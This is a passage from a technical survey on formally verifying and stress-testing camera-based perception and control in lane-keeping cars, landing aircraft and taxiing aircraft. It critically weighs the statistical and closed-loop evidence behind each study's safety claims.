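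The circle gives an error of 1 m the same weight as an error of 1 radian (57°), which suits this controller badly. At 0.9 m and 12°, an estimate with the right heading could be off in position by just over 1 m before $V$ increased, but the circle excludes any position error above 16 cm. An estimate outside the circle may therefore be harmless. Hsieh and colleagues note that the method also works with other shapes and scalings.

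### Moving the circle to where the network's estimates are

The calculation above puts the circle's center at the true values, which makes sense only if LaneNet is right on average. Hsieh and colleagues instead fit a linear function to LaneNet's estimates in each region. If $z$ is the true pair of offset and heading, the allowed estimates are

$$\{\,\hat z \;:\; \|\hat z - (A z + b)\| \le r\,\},$$

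where regression on labeled images supplies $A$ and $b$. An optimization program then finds the largest $r$ that keeps every harmful estimate outside.

A bias uses up part of the tolerance. If LaneNet's heading estimates in the example region were 4° too low on average, only 5.5° of the 9.5° would remain and the radius would fall from 0.164 to about 0.096. With a bias of more than 9.5°, even the center would be harmful at some states in the region, and the method would return an empty set.

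The regression uses LaneNet's outputs but not its weights, so the size of the network hardly matters. Computing all the sets took 18 minutes on the finest grid, which had 160 regions. Hsieh and colleagues then ran CBMC, a program that checks C code, on the controller, the equations of motion and the computed sets. CBMC confirmed that both the code and the formulas meet the requirement. The code can differ from the formulas in details such as how it computes the arctangent.

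### How often LaneNet stays inside

For each region, Hsieh and colleagues rendered at least 300 test images and calculated the share of LaneNet's estimates that fell inside the safe set, which they call precision. On the finest grid, precision exceeded 90% in several regions. They present the results as colored maps without listing the values.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, limits how far such a count can overstate the true share. With 300 images and 90% confidence, the margin is 6.2 percentage points, so 285 estimates inside the set (95%) would imply a true share of at least 88.8%. The 90% confidence applies to each region separately, and keeping it for all 160 regions together would require a margin of about 11 points.

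Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the whole system is safe in the regions with high precision, because the safe set there is likely to contain all of LaneNet's estimates. A precision of 90% does not support this, because at ten images a second, about one estimate per second would fall outside the set. One such estimate would not necessarily push the car out of its lane, but the proof would no longer apply to the run.

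The maps show low precision in two corners and in the middle of the lane. In the corners, which include the region worked out above, the car is far from the center and points away from it. LaneNet's estimates there must be biased, widely scattered or both. In the middle of the lane, precision is low mainly because of the requirement. At 10 cm and 1°, the car can lose only about 1° of steering before $V$ increases, and few perception networks are that accurate. Hsieh and colleagues consider this harmless because a car in the middle of its lane is in no danger. However, a car that drives well spends most of its time there, so an argument that relies on $V$ never increasing fails in almost every run.

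To address this, they weaken the requirement so that $V$ only has to stay below 1.27. The low values in the middle then disappear, while those in the corners remain. But in much of the map, the car now meets the requirement whatever LaneNet returns. The wheels turn at most 35°, so within one step a car in the starting range moves at most 0.21 m sideways and turns by at most 5.3°. If it is within 0.9 m of the center, $V$ therefore stays below 1.17. This covers 60 of the 80 regions on the middle grid. The braking studies had a similar group of cells, in which the car stops in time without help from the camera.

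Neither requirement keeps the car inside the regions that the study analyzed. Suppose the car is 1.2 m from the center and points 15° back toward it. If LaneNet is right on average, the safe set still includes estimates that turn the car to almost 16°. Such a turn reduces $V$, but the next state lies outside the grid, where the method defines no safe set. The proof therefore covers a single step from each region and would need a wider grid to cover a whole drive.

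The choice of requirement matters at least as much in the earlier version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021). Its main measure of error is the size of the steering angle that correct estimates would give. For a car 1 m from the center and pointing 9.1° back toward it, that angle is zero. One step later the car is at 0.96 m, where the ideal heading is 8.7°, so the measure rises to 0.4° even with perfect estimates. On the maps, such states form a diagonal band of low precision that has little to do with LaneNet.

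### Light, road and vehicle

The test images show roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. When Hsieh and colleagues tested only on two-lane roads, precision rose across the map because LaneNet's estimates varied less. The researchers did not separate day images from dawn images, so the effect of light on precision is unknown.

They also simulated a farm robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco at 1 m/s. The robot steers by turning at a commanded rate instead of angling its front wheels, so its equations of motion differ. The map has the same general pattern, with low precision in a band through the middle and in two corners. The robot also has a different perception network, surroundings and measure of error, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the vehicle model.

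Hsieh and colleagues also had the simulated car drive using estimates drawn at random from the safe sets of their coarsest grid. Over 50 runs of three seconds each, the average tracking error was close to that of the car with LaneNet. This suggests that the sets are realistic on average, at least over the roughly 8 m the car covers in three seconds.

All the evidence about LaneNet in this work comes from measurements in simulation. The proof covers the controller and the equations of motion, and it holds if the estimates stay within the sets. Hsieh and colleagues describe this condition as a strong assumption. They claim less than Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, which reported that the team had proved the safety of lane tracking.

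### Learning a contract from images

Astorga and colleagues reverse the two steps. They start from LaneNet's estimates on a finite set of images and search for a safe contract that contains all of them. A learning program generates a candidate contract as a decision tree, which can set separate limits for offset and heading. A solver then searches for a pair of true state and estimate that satisfies the contract but breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the pair becomes a negative example and the learning program runs again. The search can succeed only if none of the estimates on the given images breaks the invariant.

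Such a contract is useful when testing a car on a track where other sensors record its true position. A wrong estimate may be harmless on a dry road, so a test that only checks whether the car stays in its lane would miss it. If the contract also covers wet roads, where the same estimate could be dangerous, a test against the contract detects the error.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* applies contracts while the vehicle is moving. The method computes in advance which true states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller then acts as if a risky one of these were the true state. For example, if any offset between 0.3 and 0.7 m could produce a reading of 0.5 m, the controller might assume 0.7 m. The evaluation was in simulation. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) extend contracts to landing aircraft, whose motion is more complicated.

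### Verification in an autoencoder's compressed space

Contracts don't test how the network responds to images that fall between the samples. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) instead run a verifier on the network, using a learned model of the images. Their controllers map a front-camera image directly to a driving command. The images and commands come from a driving simulator.

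The image model is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses an image into a few numbers, the latent variables, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from them. Training minimizes the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. It also pushes the latent variables toward a chosen distribution, here a mixture of several bell curves, so that similar images get similar latent values.

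Each image in the data has a known command, such as "left" or "right", so the researchers can label its point in the compressed space with that command. They enclose the points for each command in a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. In two dimensions, the polytope for "left" might be a triangle. The triangle also contains points between those of the known images, and the decoder turns these points into new road images.

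As in the taxiing proof, the researchers join the generating network, here the decoder $D$, to the controller $F$. Alpha-beta-CROWN then checks specifications such as

$$z \in \text{left-turn polytope} \;\Rightarrow\; F(D(z)) < 0,$$

where negative values mean steering left. The researchers write safety and performance properties in this form. To test robustness, they change the brightness of the images, rotate, shift or blur them, retrain the autoencoder on the enlarged set, and repeat the check on new polytopes.

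Parameshwaran and Wang verify one step, and they distinguish this aim from the closed-loop verification of Katz and her coauthors. Katz's image generator for taxiing takes the aircraft's position and heading as input, so the equations of motion determine which images can come next. Parameshwaran and Wang's decoder takes only latent variables, so nothing in their method determines which polytope the next image belongs to after a command to steer left.

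The same data supply the labels and train the controller. A successful check therefore shows that the controller responds consistently across a group of similar images, including ones the decoder generates, but not that the labeled command would have kept the car in its lane.

### A monitor for lane lines

A contract cannot be checked on an ordinary road, because the car does not know its true position. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) instead propose that the main driving software justify its result for every image by sending a certificate to a monitor, a small separate program that can block the proposed action. The idea relies on an answer often being much easier to check than to find.

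For lane keeping, the certificate contains the camera image, the proposed left and right lane lines as quadratic curves seen from above, and the numbers needed to project those curves back into the image. In the full design, the camera signs each image cryptographically, so the driving software cannot alter it unnoticed. The monitor carries out two checks:

- The geometric check tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet (3.7 m) on a US freeway. Lines that were 3.6 m apart near the car and 4.4 m apart farther ahead would fail.
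- The conformance check tests whether the image contains markings where the lines should be. The monitor keeps only bright areas and sharp edges, slides a blurred copy of each proposed line across the result, and finds the position of the best match. The match must be strong enough and must lie on the proposed line.

Jackson and colleagues first ran the monitor on recordings of real drives with openpilot, driver-assistance software that finds lanes with a neural network. The recordings included ordinary streets and a rainy night. Several times, the monitor rejected lane lines that openpilot had placed wrongly. Some of these errors were hard to see in the camera image but obvious in a view from above. Openpilot corrected all of them within a few seconds. Because the drives were already recorded, the monitor's output had no effect on the car.

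The second test used a one-tenth-scale model racecar, with colored tape on the floor as lane lines. The car's lane finder was a simple program without machine learning. Extra pieces of tape caused it to report false lanes, and the monitor rejected all of them.

The known failures on the recordings are mostly false alarms. The monitor rejected the certificate when cars waiting at a traffic light hid the lines and when the right-hand line was badly faded. These false alarms can be dangerous too if they cause an unnecessary stop. Jackson and colleagues say the monitor was right in most cases, but they do not report how many images they tested or how many bad lines it missed. The results show that the idea can work but do not establish how reliable it is.

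The monitor has 325 lines of code, including the library functions it calls, compared with 1,072 for the racecar's lane finder. Openpilot is much larger still, with about 33 layers in its lane network alone. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that their 32-line monitor for LiDAR obstacle detection is correct, but they have not formally verified the lane monitor. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which they consider too slow for a production car. At 30 m/s, a car travels more than 5 m in that time.

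Even a verified monitor would establish only that two suitable lines appear in the image. Jackson and colleagues discuss a Tesla that almost hit a concrete barrier, presumably because its software misidentified a strip of reflected sunlight as a lane line. Their geometric check rejected the lines in that image, but a similar reflection could pass both checks. They therefore added a check that uses LiDAR to test whether points along each line lie on the ground. On the model car, they raised one strip of tape on a platform so that it looked like a normal lane line in the camera image, and the extended monitor rejected it. This version still depends on the main software's estimate of where the ground is, which is unreliable on steep or uneven roads.

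## Landing approaches verified with bounds on perception error

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li and colleagues apply a perception contract to the whole landing approach of AutoLand, a simulated fixed-wing aircraft that lands by camera. Their method searches for the conditions in which a proof is possible, whereas the lane-keeping contracts took the range of light conditions as given. Neither the proof from runway geometry in *NNLander-VeriF* nor an earlier search for failures of a landing system varied the light or weather.

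### From runway keypoints to a glide path

AutoLand's front camera records the runway, and a neural network locates known points on the runway, called keypoints, in the image. A solver then computes the camera position and direction that would make the keypoints appear at those locations.

The state consists of the aircraft's three position coordinates, yaw angle, pitch angle and speed. The camera supplies all of these except the speed. The aircraft starts 2.3 km before the touchdown point at a height of 120 m, and should descend along a 3° slope at 10 m/s. It must stay inside a sequence of boxes that get smaller toward the runway, or abort the landing.

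The controller sets the pitch rate to

$$\omega = (\theta_r - \hat\theta) + 0.001\,(z_r - \hat z),$$

where $\theta_r$ and $z_r$ are the intended pitch and height, and $\hat\theta$ and $\hat z$ are the estimates. Suppose the pitch estimate is always 1° (0.0175 radians) too high and the other estimates are correct. The controller lowers the nose, and the aircraft sinks until the height term cancels the error, which happens 0.0175 / 0.001 = 17.5 m below the intended path. By the same kind of calculation, a steady yaw error of 1° moves the aircraft only about 0.2 m sideways. A bound on perception error therefore has to be much tighter for pitch than for yaw.

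### Fitting the bound and removing light conditions

The contract allows any estimate within a radius $M_r(x)$ of a center $M_c(x)$, where $x$ is the true state. To fit both functions, the program draws random states and lighting conditions, renders an image for each, and runs the perception software on it. It then fits the center by ordinary regression on the estimates and the radius by quantile regression, which finds a curve that a chosen share of the data falls below.

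Li and colleagues wanted at least 90% of all estimates to lie inside the bound. They allowed a gap of $\epsilon$ = 1% between the share in the sample and the true share, with a probability $\delta$ = 0.1% that the gap is larger. Hoeffding's inequality then requires

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2} \approx 34{,}500$$

images, which they rounded up to 40,000.

The program next computes the reachable set for the whole approach under this bound. There are three possible outcomes:

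- The set stays inside the boxes, and the program accepts these starting states.
- At some time the set lies entirely outside the required box. The program stops and reports a counterexample.
- The set lies partly outside. The program splits the starting states into two groups, removes light conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, fits a new bound to the remaining conditions, and tries again.

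For example, suppose the aircraft has to be within 5 m of the centerline at a given point on the approach, and the bound allows sideways errors of up to 6 m. A steady error of 6 m would hold the aircraft 6 m off the line, so the proof fails. If the largest errors occur in dim light, excluding dim conditions might lower the bound to 3 m. The aircraft would then stay within about 4 m of the line, even if the error changed in the worst possible way, and the proof would succeed.

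The program does not recheck starting states that it accepted under an earlier bound. Skipping this check is sound only if each new bound lies inside the previous one. Li and colleagues observed this nesting when they compared the bounds after zero, three and six rounds of removal, but their fitting method does not guarantee it.

### Light conditions that passed and failed

The environment has two parameters. The ambient light ranges from 0.2 to 1.2, with 1.0 as the normal level, and a spotlight that represents the sun shines at an angle between −6° and 34° to the runway. Li and colleagues ran the method on two sets of starting states:

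| | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Length along the approach | 10 m | 30 m |
| Width | 10 m | 10 m |
| Height above ground | 118–122 m | 100–140 m |
| Result | Proof for part of the light range | Counterexample |

In both sets, the aircraft points almost exactly along the approach path and flies within 0.01 m/s of the intended speed.

For the smaller set, the proof succeeded after 12 rounds of refinement. The program removed many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a patch near the normal light level, with ambient light of 0.95 to 1.1 and the sun at 14° to 23°, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the keypoints. Testing only the brightest and darkest conditions would miss this failure. At the same sun angles, ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6 passed, since the sun made up for the dim surroundings.

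Removing a condition shows only that the proof failed there, so Li and colleagues simulated ten approaches in the removed conditions. Eight of them left the boxes. For the larger set, the program found a group of starting states and light conditions from which all 30 simulated approaches failed. These simulations are better evidence than the computed set because some estimates fall outside the bound.

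*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has the aircraft take its orientation from onboard sensors such as gyroscopes and use the camera only for position, which removes the pitch error described in the example above. It also requires the aircraft to converge on the intended path instead of staying inside boxes. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of deviation that must keep decreasing until the aircraft is within about 3.6 m of the path. The method found suitable conditions in the simulator and in Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varied brightness and snow.

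### Confidence per image and per flight

The final AutoLand bound contained 92.4% of the sampled estimates. With 40,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a true share of at least 91.5% with 99.9% confidence. Strictly, this calculation requires images that were not used to fit the bound, but with so many samples the difference is probably small.

The figure is an average for a randomly drawn image, taken over the sampled states and the remaining light conditions. The safety proof assumes that every estimate in a flight lies inside the bound. In 30 simulated flights under the accepted conditions, Li and colleagues recorded about 30,000 estimates, of which 98.6% were inside the bound. About 410 were outside, an average of 14 per flight, so the assumption probably failed in many of the flights.

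All 30 flights nevertheless stayed inside the boxes, and only one left the computed reachable set. A brief error outside the bound is often harmless, as it was in lane keeping. But the evidence for flights with such errors comes from simulation, and 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence.

The second case study in *Refining Perception Contracts* is a racing drone that flies through gates. Its bound on perception error is weaker and contains only 72.4% of the sampled estimates. All 20 simulated flights in the accepted fog and light conditions stayed inside the computed set, while 19 of 20 flights in the removed conditions failed.

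In a Quanta Magazine article on this work, reprinted in Nautilus, Sayan Mitra, one of the researchers, offers a "statistical guarantee" that a network meets its bounds. For AutoLand, that guarantee covers single images.

Extending the guarantee to a whole flight requires a bound that errors exceed much less often, or a different way of sampling. If a flight has 1,000 images, the chance of at least one error outside the bound can be as high as 1,000 times the chance for a single image. To keep the chance for the whole flight at or below 5%, however the errors are correlated, the bound would have to contain 99.995% of estimates.

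Conformal prediction can treat a whole flight as one sample, so errors within a flight can depend on each other in any way. It sets a bound by ranking past errors and assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. In its simplest form, someone records 99 flights, notes the largest error in each, and takes the 95th smallest of these errors as the bound. A new flight then has at least a 95% probability of staying within the bound from start to finish.

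One large error late in a flight would loosen a single error bound for the whole flight. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues therefore compute separate bounds for different regions of the state space while keeping the confidence for the whole run. Carrying these bounds through the equations of motion gave much smaller reachable sets than using bounds that vary with time, but the test cases were MountainCar and a model racing car with LiDAR, not a landing aircraft.

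### Ten simulated landings of the MiniHawk

In *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Bansal, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulate a MiniHawk landing on a rooftop helipad from about 46 m above. The MiniHawk is a small aircraft with tilting rotors that takes off and lands vertically. Unlike a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep moving along its glide path, it can hover and descend onto a target almost directly below.

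A YOLOv8 object detector draws a box around the helipad in the image from a downward-facing camera. The center of this box becomes the landing target, a planner finds a path to it, and standard autopilot software flies the path. The system is given the height of the helipad and the positions of all obstacles in advance.

Only two of the five scenarios use the detector. In the others, the target's position is either known exactly or drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 m in each horizontal direction. Two scenarios, one with the detector and one without, place another aircraft in the landing path.

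For each scenario, Bansal and colleagues computed a reachable set from ten simulated landings using Verse, the same tool that Li and colleagues used for AutoLand. Verse treats the simulator as a black box and uses the sampled runs to estimate where runs from other starting states could go. The AutoLand analysis used a separate bound on perception error and accounted for every error within it, whereas the MiniHawk analysis reflected only the perception errors that occurred in the ten runs. All the computed sets ended on the landing pad and avoided the obstacles.

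Bansal and colleagues also removed some runs by hand. They say the simulated aircraft occasionally becomes unstable, probably because numerical errors accumulate in the physics software, and that the real aircraft would not do this under the same conditions. If they are right, keeping these runs would make the reachable set reflect a fault in the simulator. But they do not report how many runs they removed or a test that confirms the cause. Repeating these landings with smaller time steps could help distinguish numerical errors from a fault in the controller.

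They describe the result as verification and conclude that the landing system is safe and reliable within the tested conditions. Here, "verify" means that a set estimated from ten selected runs meets the requirement, whereas a proof in the braking studies covered every state in a cell and every image that the surrogate could produce. Even if no runs had been removed, ten safe landings would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The tool's probabilistic guarantee could support a stronger claim, but only for runs drawn in the same way as the sample, and removing unstable runs changes that sample.

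Bansal and colleagues also had to shrink the starting region for the scenarios with another aircraft in the path. From the original region, the MiniHawk would pass the obstacle on different sides in different runs, so the set enclosing all the runs would include the obstacle. The usual solution is to divide the starting region and analyze each part separately. The researchers could not do this because they had already recorded the runs, so they chose a smaller region, with 3% of the original volume, from which the MiniHawk always passes on the same side.

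They acknowledge that more runs would make the sets more reliable and that simulation can miss failures.

### Landing perception in 2026

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents about 110,000 labeled images of runways at 260 major airports. The images come from Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and two flight simulators, and show approaches from 6 km to 280 m before the runway in good weather. In the landing pipeline the paper describes, a detector finds the runway, a second network locates its corners or other keypoints, and a solver computes the aircraft's pose. The paper's benchmark covers only the detector.

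The best overlap threshold for scoring a detector depends on how closely its box must match the runway. A detector trained on runways inside the specified approach cone achieved an average precision of 96.7% on such runways when the predicted and true boxes had to overlap by at least 50%, and 81.2% when they had to overlap by at least 75%. The test airports did not appear in the training data.

A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from every other source. The images for TinyTaxiNet and its image generator also came from X-Plane. The detector result is a reason for caution about proofs that rest on one simulator's images, although it does not measure how well taxiing networks transfer.

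For the later stages, Bougacha and colleagues point to pipelines with calibrated uncertainty. Uncertainty is calibrated if, for example, the true value falls within the stated 90% range in 90% of cases. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues trained a network on the first LARD dataset to locate the four runway corners and give a standard deviation for each coordinate. Its average error was 0.8 pixels. The stated standard deviations needed to be about 20% larger.

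The system then checks whether the four corners are consistent with one another, using a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. It finds the pose that best fits the corners, projects the known runway into the image from that pose, and measures how far the predicted corners are from the projected ones. In a test where the far end of the runway appeared 184 m too close, no pose fitted well, and the faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal ones.

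The standard deviations are slightly too small, so a threshold that should reject 1% of good images in this check rejects about 4%. At 30 images per second, that is more than one false alarm per second.

The check also misses some errors. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the pose has six unknowns, so the check can detect only two independent combinations of errors. For example, if all the corners shift to the right together, the image looks almost the same as if the aircraft had turned slightly left. Valentin and colleagues note that the check gets worse as the errors become more correlated and fails completely when they are perfectly correlated.

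The tests use separate images and include no controller or equations of motion. A closed-loop proof could not use the stated uncertainty directly as a contract, because a bell curve sets no maximum on the error. If the bound were set at three standard deviations and the errors were independent, about 2% of images would still have at least one coordinate outside the bound.

The table shows how far the closed-loop analysis extends in these landing studies.

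| Part of the system | Source | Evidence | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway detection | Bougacha and colleagues | Scores on separate images | No |
| Runway corners with uncertainty, and the consistency check | Valentin and colleagues | Tests on separate images | No |
| Keypoints, pose and control | Li and colleagues | Sampled error bound and reachable sets | Yes, in simulation |
| Helipad detection, planning and control | Bansal and colleagues | Reachable sets from ten runs per scenario | Yes, in simulation |

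Bougacha and colleagues also cite landing systems that other groups have tested in flight or simulation, and work that formally verifies a keypoint network's robustness but covers only the perception stage.

Combining the stages could introduce errors that none of these tests cover. Valentin and colleagues supply their network with image crops that already contain the correct runway. At an airport with two parallel runways of the same size, a detector could select the wrong one. That runway's four corners would fit a plausible pose, so the consistency check could accept them, and the controller would then guide the aircraft toward the wrong runway.

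## Searching simulators for failures

Falsification runs the complete loop in a simulator and looks for conditions in which the vehicle breaks its requirement. The simulator renders the images and moves the vehicle, so errors in perception, control and motion can build on one another as they would in use. The search uses only the result of each run, so the networks can have any size or structure. But each run covers only one starting state and one set of conditions, so a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

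### Scoring how close a run came to failing

The search starts from a description of the allowed conditions, such as the range of starting positions and times of day. It picks one set of conditions, simulates a run, scores how close the run came to breaking the requirement, and uses the score to choose the next conditions.

The usual score is called robustness, although it has nothing to do with the robustness of a network to pixel changes. It is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when the run breaks it. If the aircraft must stay within 1.5 m of the centerline, the score is

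$$\rho = \min_t \,(1.5 - |p_t|),$$

where $p_t$ is the cross-track error at time $t$. A run whose largest offset is 0.4 m scores 1.1, and a run that reaches 1.2 m scores 0.3. Both meet the requirement, but the lower score tells the search to try conditions similar to those of the 1.2 m run. A run that reaches 2.1 m scores −0.6 and is a counterexample.

Requirements with deadlines also have a score. Suppose the aircraft must come within 1.5 m in the first ten seconds and then stay there:

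$$\rho = \max_{0 \le t \le 10} \; \min_{t' \ge t} \,(1.5 - |p_{t'}|).$$

The minimum is the lowest margin from time $t$ to the end of the run, and the maximum is the highest such value over all allowed $t$. The taxiing run with perfect estimates starts 5 m from the line, is 0.87 m away after ten seconds and keeps getting closer, so it scores 1.5 − 0.87 = 0.63. If the 1.5 m limit applied from the start, the same run would score −3.5.

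Search methods use the score to choose which conditions to simulate next. Simulated annealing makes small changes to the conditions and keeps those that lower the score. It occasionally keeps a change that raises the score, to avoid getting stuck in a local minimum. The cross-entropy method simulates a batch of runs, keeps those with the lowest scores, and draws the next batch from similar conditions.

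Even a guided search often misses failures. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) applies simulated annealing to models of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16, all without cameras. Its requirements were chosen so that the search would find a violation in 55% to 90% of attempts. The other 10% to 45% missed existing violations.

Simulation time limits how many runs a search can make. In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), one full simulation of a drone took more than 24 seconds to reach a known fault. A reduced model, which kept only the behavior relevant to the requirement, took less than half a second. At those speeds, 4,000 runs would take about 27 hours with the full simulation and half an hour with the reduced model.

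Random sampling may be enough to find failures when they are common. For the braking car, Akinwande and colleagues found most of the failing runs by sampling starting states and latent values uniformly, before attempting any proofs.

A simulator with unrealistic images can also produce counterexamples that would not occur in the real world. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving system failed all three runs on a simulator's standard images but completed all three with a more realistic renderer, as it did on the real road.

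### Four thousand runs of Boeing's TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues tested Boeing's TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test conditions, runs the simulator and records the scores. They described the conditions in Scenic, a programming language for defining scenes and their probabilities, and used X-Plane as the simulator. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley members of the team which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data.

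They varied six parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Starting distance from the centerline | Up to 8 m on either side |
| Starting distance along the runway | 0–2,000 m |
| Starting heading | Up to 30° to either side |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25–100% |

In more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, the aircraft met the ten-second requirement in 55.2% of runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. Failures were so easy to find that Fremont and colleagues drew these conditions at random and did not use the scores to guide the search.

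The percentages depend on the chosen conditions. For example, half of the runs start more than 4 m from the centerline, which would be unusual at an airport. The percentages measure performance across a deliberately wide range of conditions, not how often an aircraft in service would fail.

### Tracing failures to their causes

The scores were more useful for diagnosis. Fremont and colleagues plotted them against each parameter to look for conditions in which the typical score dropped.

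Scores were consistently low in the early morning, which the researchers attribute to dim light. Scores also dropped, to about −30, when the aircraft started 1,350 to 1,500 m along the runway, which means it ended up more than 30 m from the centerline. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images the crossing interrupts both the centerline and the edge markings.

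At 8 am, the network did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. The aircraft's own shadow may explain the afternoon result. In the images, the shadow appears shortly after noon and then moves across the picture during the afternoon, and clouds make it much fainter. Bright light alone could not be the problem, because the network did very well at noon.

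To test this explanation, the researchers fixed the starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They simulated the runs with X-Plane's shadows on, then again with them off. The afternoon scores rose and fell sharply with shadows on, but these fluctuations disappeared when the shadows were off. This is much stronger evidence than the plots, because only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs.

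Fremont and colleagues then replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and repeated the failed runs. Every run met the requirement, so the wrong estimates had caused all the failures. A controller that tolerated larger errors might still have prevented some of these failures.

### Retraining the network

The simplest repair was to retrain the network on the same number of images as before, but from the same range of conditions as the tests. The table compares the original network with three retrained versions.

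| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The evenly spread sample comes from a Halton sequence, which places each new point in a gap between earlier ones, whereas random samples leave clusters and gaps by chance. The two versions met the requirement almost equally often, but the one trained on the even sample left the runway far less. Retraining also removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. But the training images and the tests came from the same runway and range of conditions, so the improvement may not carry over to other airports.

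The crossing remained a problem for both versions. For the last version in the table, Fremont and colleagues raised the share of training images taken between 1,200 and 1,600 m from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 m from 20% to 35%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several meters from the centerline. This version did worse than the other two over the rest of the runway.

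Fremont and colleagues applied a guided search, the cross-entropy method, to the version trained on random images, and it found the same weak spots without anyone inspecting the plots. After about 1,200 runs, the method placed 79% of its starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 m along the runway, compared with 10% in the original distribution. Another 16% were between 1,200 and 1,400 m, and 5% were in the first 200 m.

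Training on such failures did not help, however. The researchers enlarged the same version's training set by 20% and trained it further. Adding ordinary images raised the success rate from 82% to 85%. Adding images from the conditions that the guided search had selected left it at 82%, and adding images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73%. Even the best version fails in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. They also note that TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing does not intend to deploy.

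### The most likely sequence of disturbances

Skid marks, reflective puddles and paint spots on the pavement can also affect the estimates. Julian and colleagues represent such disturbances as small changes to pixels. Their small taxiing network performed well in 400 ordinary simulations. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was 0.29 m from the centerline on average and never more than 1.02 m away. They then used adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure.

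The method measures a disturbance by $\delta$, the largest change to any pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It assumes that small disturbances are more likely than large ones, following a bell curve, and that disturbances at different steps are independent. The likelihood of a sequence is therefore the product of the likelihoods of its steps, or the sum of their logarithms. The published totals match a standard deviation of 0.01 and a score per step of

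$$\log p = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\delta}{0.01}\right)^2 - 0.92.$$

A disturbance of 0.028 scores −4.84 per step, for a total of −125.8 over 26 steps. A disturbance of 0.040 scores −8.92 per step, for a total of −98.1 over 11 steps. By this measure, the shorter sequence is more likely, even though its disturbances are larger.

During the search, each step contributes its likelihood score, and a run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty that grows with the aircraft's remaining distance from failure. This steers the search toward reaching a failure before making the sequence more likely.

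Searching over the 128 pixels directly would be impractical, so Julian and colleagues use Marabou, a neural network verifier, to reduce the choice at each step to one number. For a given image and $\delta$, Marabou checks whether any permitted disturbance can change the steering command by at least $\epsilon$. Ten queries with different values of $\epsilon$ run in parallel, and each round narrows the range that contains the largest possible change by a factor of 11. Once this range is narrow enough, the program uses the disturbance found to change the steering most. The search only chooses the disturbance's strength and whether it pushes the steering left or right.

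Most experiments used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and extends the most promising branches. When every disturbance had to be the maximum size, the search found no failure at 0.027 but found one at 0.028.

The failures at larger sizes developed in different ways. At 0.040, pushing the steering left at every step was enough to drive the aircraft off the taxiway. At 0.035, a constant push was too weak, but the search found a sequence that first turned the aircraft right and then swung it sharply left across the centerline and over the edge.

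For comparison, Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou with 5,000 random disturbances per image and used the one that changed the command most. At a disturbance size of 0.035, the aircraft never got more than 5 m from the centerline, which shows how much the verifier helps. Harmful disturbances are evidently very rare among all disturbances of that size, but the likelihood score treats disturbances of the same size as equally likely. The score can therefore rank sequences but not estimate how often they would occur on a real taxiway.

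The tree search also does not always find the most likely failure. When it could choose among three disturbance strengths up to 0.035, each in either direction, its best sequence scored −249.5. It could have chosen a sequence that had scored −147.9 using only the strongest disturbances. A neural network trained to select from the same disturbances did better than the tree search, scoring −166.7. Training took 24 to 36 hours, compared with 1 to 6 hours for the tree search, but the trained network could select disturbances from any starting state.

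In the failing runs, the disturbances changed the steering most when the aircraft crossed the centerline in the gap between two painted dashes. Julian and colleagues repeated the attack from other positions along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed between dashes and stayed on the taxiway otherwise.

### Mapping the states that lead to failure

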